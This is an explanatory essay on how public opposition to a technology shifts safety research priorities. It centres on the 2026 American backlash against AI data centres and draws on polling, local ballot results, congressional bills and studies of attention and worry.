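# How public backlash against a technology reshapes its safety research agenda

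## What does it mean for a backlash to reshape safety research?

The public has opposed many new technologies, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. This opposition often starts from harms that people can see close to home, such as a higher electricity bill or a lost job. Specialists in the same technology may worry more about rarer and far larger harms, such as a reactor meltdown or an engineered pandemic. Both groups want changes from the same companies and governments, and they draw on some of the same money and political attention.

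Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current case. On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 47 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, attributes the result much more to household bills than to the technology. People who work on catastrophic AI outcomes disagree about whether this helps them. The writer Andy Masley, who is worried about advanced AI, calls the backlash "neutral to somewhat negative" for AI safety. Alex McCoy, a political organiser interviewed in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, thinks protests about jobs, surveillance and data centres are the ones that will matter. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "help" can mean more money, a larger share of the money, better laws or better questions.

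### Terms

A backlash against a technology is broad, organised public opposition to it or to the companies and agencies behind it. Political scientists sometimes define the word more strictly. Alter and Zürn, in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, require three things: a wish to return to an earlier state of society, goals and tactics outside normal politics, and entry into mainstream public debate. That definition would exclude much of what matters here. For example, residents who vote down a data centre over their town's water supply are using an ordinary ballot, and they may not want to return to an earlier state of society.

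Catastrophic risk means the chance of very large harm, such as a pandemic, a reactor meltdown, nuclear war or loss of control over AI. A side issue is any other harm that drives opposition to a technology. Calling a harm a side issue does not imply that it is unimportant or that people are wrong to fear it. One American in five reports having cut back on groceries to pay the electricity bill, according to a Consumer Reports survey that Lundry cites, and for those households the bill is the main issue. Some critics would reverse the ranking. Schneier, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, urges political organisers to resist concentrated wealth and power and regards the talk of superintelligence in election campaigns as hyperbole.

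The same complaint can be about a side issue or a major risk, depending on how bad an outcome the person complaining has in mind. Anger at the power of a few AI companies looks like a side issue when it concerns market dominance or campaign donations. But Masley counts extreme concentration of power, up to a stable totalitarian world government, among the biggest risks of advanced AI.

A safety research agenda consists of the questions about a technology's harms that receive money, staff and official attention. A backlash could improve public safety while damaging this research, or the reverse. For example, a permanent ban on a dangerous technology might make everyone safer but put the people who studied its dangers out of work.

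### How public anger reaches research

The most obvious way a backlash can reshape safety research is through funding. Legislators who hear from worried voters can pay for studies, and so can charities that grow out of a movement. Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that a movement thinks worthwhile but that nobody has funded or finished. Even when a cause attracts much more money, that money may not reach the neglected research. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) brings together four case studies, including one of breast cancer activism in Britain. That activism had been growing for thirty years, but most of the activists backed the priorities of mainstream cancer research, and only a marginal group pressed for work on environmental causes.

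Laws and new agencies work differently, because rules about who has to prove what also determine which studies people have a reason to do. Frickel and colleagues describe a dispute over chlorine in the Great Lakes region in the early 1990s. American and Canadian regulators restricted a chlorinated chemical only when there was detailed evidence against that specific chemical. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the two governments, wanted to presume the whole class dangerous. Under the existing rule, public scientists tested substances one at a time. The proposed rule would have required companies to develop alternatives to chlorine and show which remaining uses were both essential and safe. The same fear of toxic chemicals would therefore have led to different research under each rule.

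Legislation can also create a body with standing authority over research. Campaigning by animal rights groups helped bring about the American Animal Welfare Act of 1985, which requires federally funded research institutions to keep committees on the care and use of animals. Such a body has an advantage over a single grant because it can keep working after the public loses interest.

Researchers' careers and reputations are a less visible channel. In 2003 Republican members of Congress questioned a set of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and a much longer list compiled by a conservative lobbying group reached the agency soon afterwards. Most of the grants concerned sexual behaviour and drug use. The NIH defended every one and withdrew no money. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the scientists involved, and 82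 of 162 replied:

- 51% had removed "red flag" words, such as "gay" or "needle-exchange", from later grant applications.
- 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and another 7% had reframed their work to make it less sensitive.
- Four people had changed careers or moved: two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

About a tenth said the episode had strengthened their commitment, though they also censored themselves. The attack came from politicians and a lobby group, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a mass backlash would do. But the mechanism is more general. Researchers can stop asking certain questions while their field's budget stays the same, and anyone who looks only at spending will miss the change.

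A backlash against one scientist can be enough to change what others study. Frickel and colleagues report interviews with 41 researchers at leading American universities, in which scientists described learning the limits of acceptable work from what had happened to others. One had decided to work only with animals such as mice and fruit flies, never primates, to avoid attracting activists.

Researchers also need access to the thing they study. Protest can create access, as when residents living near a Shell plant in Norco, Louisiana, collected their own air samples in buckets and used them to challenge official assurances. But a moratorium, meaning a temporary halt to research, approval or construction, may stop both hazardous experiments and the experiments that would have measured the hazard. A backlash can also reduce access less directly, by making the object of study harder to locate.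 The most advanced AI models are currently trained at a small number of enormous sites, which makes it easier for outsiders to know where training happens. Masley points out that pressure to spread the computers among smaller buildings would make this harder.

### Four outcomes

Spillover happens when concern about one harm increases the attention or resources given to another. Suppose voters angry about electricity prices elect a legislature that sets up an AI inspectorate. Once the inspectors have staff and legal powers, they also begin testing for loss of control, though the voters never asked for those tests.

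Crowding out is the opposite effect, in which one harm gets less attention or fewer resources because they went to another. A legislative committee with time for only one AI bill may choose one on data centres. Masley fears a similar outcome, in which a politician gets credit for acting on AI by backing a construction ban, and a later bill on the most capable models then looks unnecessary.

Redirection means that researchers study different hazards. It can accompany either of the other two or happen with no change in spending, for instance when a toxicology group moves from explosions to water pollution on the same grant.

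A backlash can also destroy a safety technology or a research programme. Unlike crowding out, this can happen without money moving to research on another harm. The work ends because opponents object to the technology or practice it belongs to. Alcohol researchers interviewed for *Undone Science* wanted to run trials in which alcoholics learn to drink in moderation, but felt unable to because a strong body of opinion held that lifelong abstinence was the only acceptable goal. Others were reluctant to study programmes that hand out clean needles to reduce harm, because opponents objected that these programmes seemed to tolerate drug use.

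### A budget that both sides can claim

People can agree on how a backlash changed safety spending and still disagree about the result. Before a backlash, a hypothetical field spends 100 units on safety research, including 10 on catastrophic risk. Afterwards it spends 200, including 15 on catastrophic risk. Spending on catastrophic risk has increased, but its share of the total has fallen from 10% to 7.5%.

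| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All safety research | 100 | 200 |
| Research on catastrophic risk | 10 | 15 |
| Share for catastrophic risk | 10% | 7.5% |

Work on the worst outcome has grown by half, but its share of the total has fallen by a quarter, because only 5 of the 100 new units went to this problem, which could kill the most people. People who welcome the backlash and people who regret it can therefore both cite accurate figures. By the definitions above, this is certainly redirection, because the mix of research has changed. Whether it is also spillover or crowding out depends on what the 10 units would have become without the backlash, which the table doesn't show.

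Which figure matters more depends on what was holding the work back. If the catastrophe researchers lacked salaries and equipment, the amount matters more and they are better off. But if the rush of new money raises the cost of hiring researchers by half, 15 units would buy only what 10 bought before. If the researchers instead depended on the attention of a minister who reads three reports a month, the share matters more, since their report now has more competition.

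### How to judge a case

Five questions make it possible to compare episodes as different as a dispute over crops and a dispute over reactors.

1. What drove the opposition?
2. What research followed?
3. Did that research address the worst outcome?
4. Did it last?
5. What would probably have happened anyway?

The question about motives comes first because the answer can rule out a case. If protesters feared the catastrophe itself, and research on it followed, the episode may show that protest works, but it is little evidence about protest over side issues. "Research" must include grants, staff, legal powers and permission to examine the technology, as well as studies that people quietly abandoned.

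A large research programme can still miss the worst outcome. In the chlorine dispute, critics of testing chemicals one at a time argued that it could never cover the tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of chlorinated compounds and by-products. They said each call for more testing therefore helped sustain a system that was bound to fail. A programme's duration should be checked separately from its size, because a burst of funding at the height of public anger may leave nothing behind, while a small office with permanent staff may still be producing work decades later.

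The hardest question by far is what would have happened without the backlash. The table for the invented field would be the same whether spending on catastrophic risk had previously been growing or shrinking. Suppose the "after" figures come three years later. If spending had been growing by 20% a year, the 10 units would have reached about 17 on that trend, so the actual 15 looks like a loss. If spending had been shrinking by 10% a year, the 10 units would have fallen to about 7, so the backlash seems to have doubled spending.

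Real cases rarely show such a clear trend, and protest and research can rise together because of a common cause, without either causing the other. A technology that spreads quickly, for example, gives the public more to object to and experts more reason to study its dangers. An accident can have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether there was a backlash at all. What looks like one may be an extreme form of the ordinary swing of opinion against whatever has recently changed, as Good Authority's *Good to know what is public backlash* explains, and people can be sure which it was only in hindsight.

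Lost research is even harder to count, because a study that nobody proposed leaves no record. Kempner could find abandoned projects only by surveying scientists. The survey covered only those whose grants had been attacked, and about half of them did not answer. Those who did had to judge whether they would have continued a project if their grants had not been attacked.

Some evidence can narrow the range of plausible effects. Budgets from before the controversy show whether a programme was already growing, and minutes and letters sometimes record why officials made a decision. Countries that had the technology without the protest offer an imperfect comparison, because their industries and governments usually differ too.

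## What do opponents of AI object to?

American opinion turned against data centres within a year. Heatmap, a news site on climate and energy, has polled registered voters four times, each time explaining briefly that data centres power the internet, apps and AI before asking: "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" In August 2025 voters were almost evenly split, with 44% in support and 42% opposed. By February 2026 support had fallen to 28% and opposition had risen to 52%. In May, Masley notes, the figures were 21% and 71%. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that 75% were opposed in August 2026, with more than six in ten voters strongly opposed.

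In March 2026, the polling company Gallup asked Americans for the first time whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that 71% opposed it, 48% strongly, and 27% favoured it. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, a figure that has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

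Other pollsters find less opposition, partly because they offer different answer choices. Gallup gave people four options and no middle one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes a summer survey that let people say they neither supported nor opposed a local data centre. A quarter chose that answer, 61% opposed and 14% supported. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from a think tank that wants more data centres built, puts opposition at 46% and support at 26%. So it is unclear how large the majority against local data centres is, or whether there always is one. The rise in opposition is better established, because Annenberg's surveys also show it, from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer.

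### From opinion to bans

Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). That was about as many projects as in all of 2025. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026), also citing Data Center Watch, reports that the number of organised opposition groups doubled to 833, in 49 states. However, delayed projects may still go ahead, and Heatmap counted only about 25 cancellations that quarter.

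State governments hesitated at first. Mehlman (2026), in *Six-Chart Sunday*, counted 14 states that had considered bans on data centres by about June, and 13 of those attempts had failed. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium that fellow Democrats had sought. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on new permits, though Governor Kathy Hochul had said such decisions belonged to municipalities. By the time Annenberg published its summer survey, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, boasted in 2025 of a $20 billion Amazon investment, but in August 2026 he criticised "predatory developers" and signed an order with new rules on energy costs, the environment and local consent (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*).

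Towns and counties went further. Mehlman counted more than 100 local moratoria, and then came the votes of 3 November. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, lists 41 measures on that day, of which 40 went against data centres. Six earlier votes in 2026 had gone the same way, so Lundry's 46 wins out of 47 matches the total for the year and not for the one day. The 40 results were of two kinds:

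- Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. These included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria.
- They rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres, such as four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments. Three more measures, two in Arkansas and one in North Dakota, were due for a vote in December.

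These results are a poor sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and a town where nobody has proposed a data centre has little reason to vote on one. Nine of the measures were also non-binding. But opposition in Ohio extends beyond the towns that voted. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

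The binding measures mostly regulate land, electricity, water and money. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Grove City now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Under that rule, a company could train a dangerous AI model without a vote at a 40-acre site that draws 19 megawatts and stays under the water limit, while a 60-acre warehouse would need a vote. The campaigns have given local voters new legal powers over buildings and the resources they use.

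### Own words and ready-made lists

In April 2026 Gallup asked people to explain their view of a local data centre in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned its use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills.

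AI itself came up less often. According to Gallup figures reported by the news site Zeale, 14% of the answers expressed a negative view of AI, 13% raised a specific concern such as misuse, privacy or over-reliance, and 12% mentioned jobs or AI replacing workers. One person could give several reasons, so these groups may overlap. Masley estimates that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI, depending on how much the first two groups overlap. Including the answers about jobs would raise the maximum to 39%, if nobody appears in two groups, so most opponents gave reasons that did not mention AI.

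People give different answers when they choose from a list. In May, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 people what they would think about if someone proposed a data centre nearby (*What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town*, 2026).

| Concern | Gallup, April: opponents' own words | Verasight, May: chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Resources or environment | 50% | 50% |
| Higher bills or other costs | about 20% | 59% |
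| Jobs lost to AI | 12% | 44% |
| AI's wider effects | 14% general, 13% specific | 37% |

Concern about the environment is about equally common in both columns, but worry about AI and jobs is nearly four times as common when the pollster suggests it. The categories do not match exactly, and Gallup's figures cover only opponents of data centres, while Verasight's cover everyone. The second difference makes the contrast more striking, since opponents of data centres should be more worried about AI than other people.

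The same gap appeared within a single survey. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, put both open and closed questions to about 3,200 adults in June. The most common words in opponents' open answers were "water", "resources" and "environment". But when asked how far each of five factors, including the development of AI, had influenced them, close to 80% of opponents said that all five had.

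Listing concerns in a poll also has a weakness, because people tend to agree with whatever is listed. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, commissioned a July poll that offered six concerns about data centre construction. Higher electricity bills, deals made without public input and taxpayer subsidies each worried 77% of voters. Industrial noise worried the fewest, at 73%. With scores this close, it is hard to tell which concern matters most. None of the six was about AI, so the poll could not have detected a fear of it.

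Some pollsters avoid both problems by making people choose. Masley cites a Fox News poll from July that asked opponents for their primary reason, and most named an immediate effect of the buildings. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that resources and costs dominate when people have to choose, and that water use matters more to them than permanent jobs. Answers in people's own words probably show what comes to mind first. Lists better show what people will agree with once a campaigner mentions it, which matters to anyone hoping to turn the backlash towards another cause.

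### Do data centres stand in for AI?

Many commentators think data centres are a substitute target for opposition to AI itself. Brookings calls them a proxy through which citizens express their views on AI, because they are its most visible part. Platformer names fear of losing work as a primary anxiety behind the opposition. On this reading, residents talk about water because a town council can refuse a water connection but has no say over whether a company trains a new model.

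The most direct evidence comes from polls that vary the stated purpose of a data centre. When ITIF asked whether America should build more data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% said yes and 24% said no. For data centres that train AI models, 31% said yes and 33% said no. Masley points out that AI data centres are bigger, so people may be reacting to size. But offices use little water, and a new AI laboratory's office space still did slightly worse (34% support, 29% opposition) than an ordinary local office complex (35% support, 25% opposition). That suggests AI itself slightly reduces support, though one question was about the country and the other about people's own community.

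The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) compared data centres with landfills, distribution warehouses and nuclear power plants in a randomised experiment. It concluded that people weigh the advantages and drawbacks of the other three as facilities, but treat a proposed data centre as a question about the whole AI industry.

Masley argues for taking opponents at their word, but worries about advanced AI and so would prefer the other explanation to be true. If the anger were really aimed at technology companies, people should dislike those companies and their other buildings. Yet only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are popular. Masley attributes the backlash mainly to years of news stories about water and electricity, some of them misleading. Masley also admits that this conclusion is convenient,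 and has withdrawn a supporting claim about how much support rises when voters learn that a data centre will recycle its water.

Annenberg's surveys provide stronger evidence for the same view. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users. If people objected to data centres mainly as a stand-in for AI, heavy users should be much less opposed to them than non-users.

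The longer trends are less clear. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, according to Pew Research Center (2026). But the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In polling by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by Semafor, nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

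Both readings are probably partly right. Dislike of AI changed little in four months, so it does not explain a 12-point rise well, and news about bills and water fits the timing better. But dislike of AI can still make data centres less popular, and Public First reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to them. Personal experience of noise or dry taps cannot account for much of the national figure, because only 8% of opponents in a June poll knew of a data centre near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Most other opponents must be relying on what they have read or heard, or on electricity bills whose causes they cannot identify.

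The dispute matters less for catastrophic risk than it first appears, because people in these polls who dread AI seldom dread a catastrophe. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, and people were most negative about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), based on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, reports that people expect AI to make life worse in personal ways, such as by eroding relationships. In a poll cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), more than 70% of Americans said AI is advancing too quickly, an answer that could reflect fear of losing a job as easily as fear of losing control over AI. On either reading, then, anger over data centres is anger over side issues.

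### Strong feelings, low priority

People who strongly oppose a nearby data centre do not usually rank it among the country's main problems. Mehlman notes that voters do not mention AI or data centres when asked for their top concern. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports a July survey in which 28% of likely voters chose threats to democracy as the top issue, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare. That leaves 16% for all other subjects, including AI. Some people who chose the economy may have been thinking of their electricity bills, but their answers would not have been recorded as concern about AI.

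This can be reconciled with the ballot results. A measure on a local data centre covers only that subject, so a voter who ranks the subject tenth can still vote against the centre. In Verasight's poll, 40% said they would sign a petition against a local data centre and 20% would attend a protest. Many opponents would also accept compensation. When the National Security Institute asked non-supporters what one-time tax rebate would win their support, the median answer was $10,000, though 22% would accept nothing below $1 million.

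In elections for office, voters weigh data centres against every other issue, but candidates still found the subject useful in 2026. Sherrod Brown made it central to his winning Senate campaign in Ohio, and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, ran advertisements attacking a Democratic opponent for welcoming AI data centres. An issue can influence politicians without being anyone's top priority if nearly all the voters who care about it are on one side.

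### Two bills from Bernie Sanders

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the first bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres. The idea came from the left, but Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports a May poll of 4,118 registered voters in which Democrats backed it by 66% to 19% and Republicans by 55% to 28%. Congress has not imposed a moratorium. In late November officials in Cochise County, Arizona, were still arguing with the state's attorney general over a data centre that Elon Musk's SpaceX wants to build there.

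Sanders's next bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was about AI systems themselves. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would outlaw AI that far surpasses human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason explained in November 2026 in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. This bill has not become law either. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

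The first bill would restrict what companies build, whatever they use it for, while the second would restrict what their AI can do and so addresses the worst outcomes much more directly. Sanders introduced both in the same year, which is one counterexample to Masley's fear that the first kind of bill would displace the second. Other members of Congress could still treat a vote on data centres as enough action on AI.

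The order of the bills also does not prove that anger over data centres led to the second one. Annenberg's surveys offer a small test of that idea. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points from spring to summer, while the share of Americans who think the government has done too little to regulate AI was statistically unchanged, at 68%. That share should have risen if opposition to data centres were building support for controls on AI, or fallen if it were crowding that support out.

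## Does attention to one harm take it away from another?

Annenberg's surveys suggest that Americans can turn against data centres without changing their minds about regulating AI, but a few months of polling cannot settle whether the two concerns compete. People have argued about this since at least 2023. Until recently, the complaint was mostly that talk of human extinction distracted the public from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Now people who fear a catastrophe worry that water and electricity bills will use up the public's concern. Both complaints assume that the amount of concern is fixed. A legislature's time or a research budget might be limited in this way even if one person's worries are not.

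### Doomsday headlines and everyday worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments with 10,800 participants to test the older complaint that such narratives are a distraction. The experiments ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

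Three groups of participants read five news headlines with their opening lines. The first group read about AI as a threat to human existence, the second about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed up probability and seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. They used all three measures in the third experiment.

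The table shows the effects of the headlines about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The last column corrects for this, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
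| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

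The only sign of distraction is the −0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The figures from the third experiment imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points out of ten, so if reading about extinction does reduce concern about immediate harms, the reduction is probably small.

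A backlash over bias or lost jobs raises the opposite question of whether reading about these harms makes people less worried about catastrophe. In their article, Hoes and Gilardi plot how each group rated existential risks, including the group that read headlines about present harms, but they do not estimate how those headlines affected existential concern. Their data are public, so someone could calculate this effect.

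The effect may not be the same in both directions. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones whatever they had read, and firmly held worries may be harder to dislodge than barely formed ones. But the extinction headlines in the first experiment also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. If bad news about AI makes people think worse of it in general, stories about deepfakes could also make a catastrophe seem more plausible.

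Five headlines are also little exposure compared with a year of local campaigning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends talking about harms close to home because this raises concern about AI, but a person can become much more concerned about AI without thinking about extinction at all.

### A limit on worry or a limit on attention

The psychologist Elke Weber developed the finite pool of worry hypothesis to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It holds that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so someone who becomes more worried about one threat becomes less worried about others. The hypothesis seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when Weber and another psychologist, Lorraine Whitmarsh, each found that economic trouble had displaced concern about climate change.

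COVID-19 provided a harsher test. Weber and Whitmarsh each joined a team that ran one, and neither team found much support for the hypothesis.

*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers of 1,858 British residents who were surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

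Some of this steadiness may be due to other events. The Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires took place between the two surveys, and could have raised concern while the virus lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the pandemic was far closer to people's own lives. Only 3% of the sample said they or a relative had taken part in an Extinction Rebellion protest. The researchers suggest instead that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If so, the finding may not apply to catastrophic AI risk, a newer and less settled worry for most people.

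Weber's team separated worry from attention. Their second hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, is that people who give more attention to one threat give less to others, regardless of how their worries change. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues tracked both worry and attention during the pandemic in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. An earlier poster from the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person became more worried about COVID-19, that person's worry about climate change tended to rise too.

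Some studies do find that worry fell. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) covers nearly 24 million posts about climate change from 2018 to 2022. These posts expressed fear and anxiety less often when COVID-19 surged, even after the researchers allowed for news coverage, natural disasters and the 2020 election. The effect was strongest in 2020 and then faded. But the most anxious users may have switched to posting about the virus, which would make the remaining climate tweets calmer even if nobody had become less worried about the climate.

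Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review many of the other tests and find mixed results. During the pandemic, climate concern dipped slightly in Norway but rose in several other European countries. In their own survey of 2,014 adults in Ukraine in autumn 2023, 52% said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49% were rather or very worried about personally suffering bad weather related to climate change in the next three years. There is no pre-war figure for comparison, but the result is hard to reconcile with a small, fixed pool of worry.

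Two findings still give reason to doubt that worry about data centres will leave worry about catastrophe untouched. Some of the support for the finite pool comes from recessions, when the competing worry is about money, and much of the anger at data centres is also about money, in the form of household bills. The review also describes a large European experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression won less support for climate policies than messages about climate alone. People might stay just as worried about a threat but be less willing to act on it, and politicians respond mainly to that willingness.

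### Why political attention is scarcer

The evidence that attention is limited is much more consistent. Evensen and colleagues found that the word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets with a location in the year to February 2020, but in only 0.064% from March to August 2020, when "Covid" appeared in about 1.5%. If the pandemic had displaced every other subject equally, climate's share should have fallen by only a few percent, even allowing for tweets about the virus that used other words. Instead it fell by more than half. The pandemic apparently displaced mostly other public problems, while people kept tweeting about everyday subjects such as football.

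Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found the same pattern from day to day, with fewer tweets about climate change when there were more COVID-19 cases and deaths. Web searches about climate change reached their highest level in years after Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019 but had dropped to new lows by the next summer, as University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reports. The article warns that a risk seems less dangerous while people's attention is elsewhere, so a long enough loss of attention might reduce worry after all.

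In the data behind the 2020 poster, more attention to COVID-19 went with less attention to climate change and terrorism, but with more attention to unemployment and the economy. People could see that the pandemic was causing job losses, so news about one was also news about the other. Similarly, anger about data centres may draw attention to loss of control over AI if people see a connection between the two, and away from it if they don't. Someone who objects to a data centre because of its water use has no particular reason to connect it with loss of control.

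Legislatures have less room than the public to take up new concerns. A voter can start worrying about a second harm without giving anything up, but a legislator who takes up a second bill needs staff to draft it, a committee to hold hearings and a place in the queue for a vote. In the American Congress, any bill that has not passed when the two-year term ends has to start again. Committees let a legislature work on farming and defence at the same time, but bills on the same technology often go to the same few committees and depend on the same few interested members. The similarity between AI harms may therefore help concern spread from one to another in a person's mind, while making two AI bills compete more than an AI bill and a farm bill would. The fear that a construction moratorium would satisfy the demand for AI regulation is about this competition between bills.

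Legislators can avoid the problem by putting both subjects in one bill. They often do this, but it works only if someone involved wants the second subject included.

The political window also closes. Anthony Downs, an economist, described the process in 1972 in *Up and Down with Ecology*. Downs's "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. The problem exists, and some experts may already be alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
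2. The public discovers the problem with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it.
3. People realise what a solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem gets little attention, but the laws and agencies from the earlier stages may remain.

Downs based the cycle on observation rather than measurement. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by counting the 2,071 times the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. They chose this over counting spending because budgets can grow automatically, for instance when more people qualify for a benefit, whereas somebody has to decide to set up an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak. In defence, 61% of the events occurred in the 1940s, and in environmental policy, 67% occurred in the 1970s.

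In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood could make the comparison, such as welfare and transport, activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. An agency's employees want to keep their jobs, and often other people benefit from its work, so both groups will defend it after the public has moved on. Even a brief competition for attention can therefore have lasting effects. If a wave of anger about AI produces only a permanent office for siting data centres, that office will probably still exist when the next bill on dangerous models comes up, and its staff may or may not be interested in those models.

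Peters and Hogwood's figures do not show one subject pushing out another. Energy and the environment might have competed for attention when oil prices soared in the 1970s, but organisational events increased in both. Those in energy rose from 3 in the 1960s to 40 between 1970 and mid-1982, and those in environmental policy rose from 11 to 22, although the number of entirely new environmental bodies fell from nine to six. Attention to the two related subjects seems to have grown together, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

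### Disease campaigns and the research budget

Competition between harms should be easiest to see in funding, since the same grant can't be spent twice. During the 1980s and 1990s, groups of American patients began to lobby for research on their own diseases, and critics worried that they would take money from each other. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best tested this in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), using federal research funding for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. She found that diseases with active campaigns got more money, and that the campaigns changed how the rest was divided.

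The increases mostly did not come from cuts to funding for other diseases. Best (2019) concludes in *Budget Battles* that disease lobbying "rarely became a zero-sum game", because campaigns did best when the NIH budget was growing. Congress doubled that budget between 1998 and 2003, so a new breast cancer programme could expand during those years without another programme having to close.

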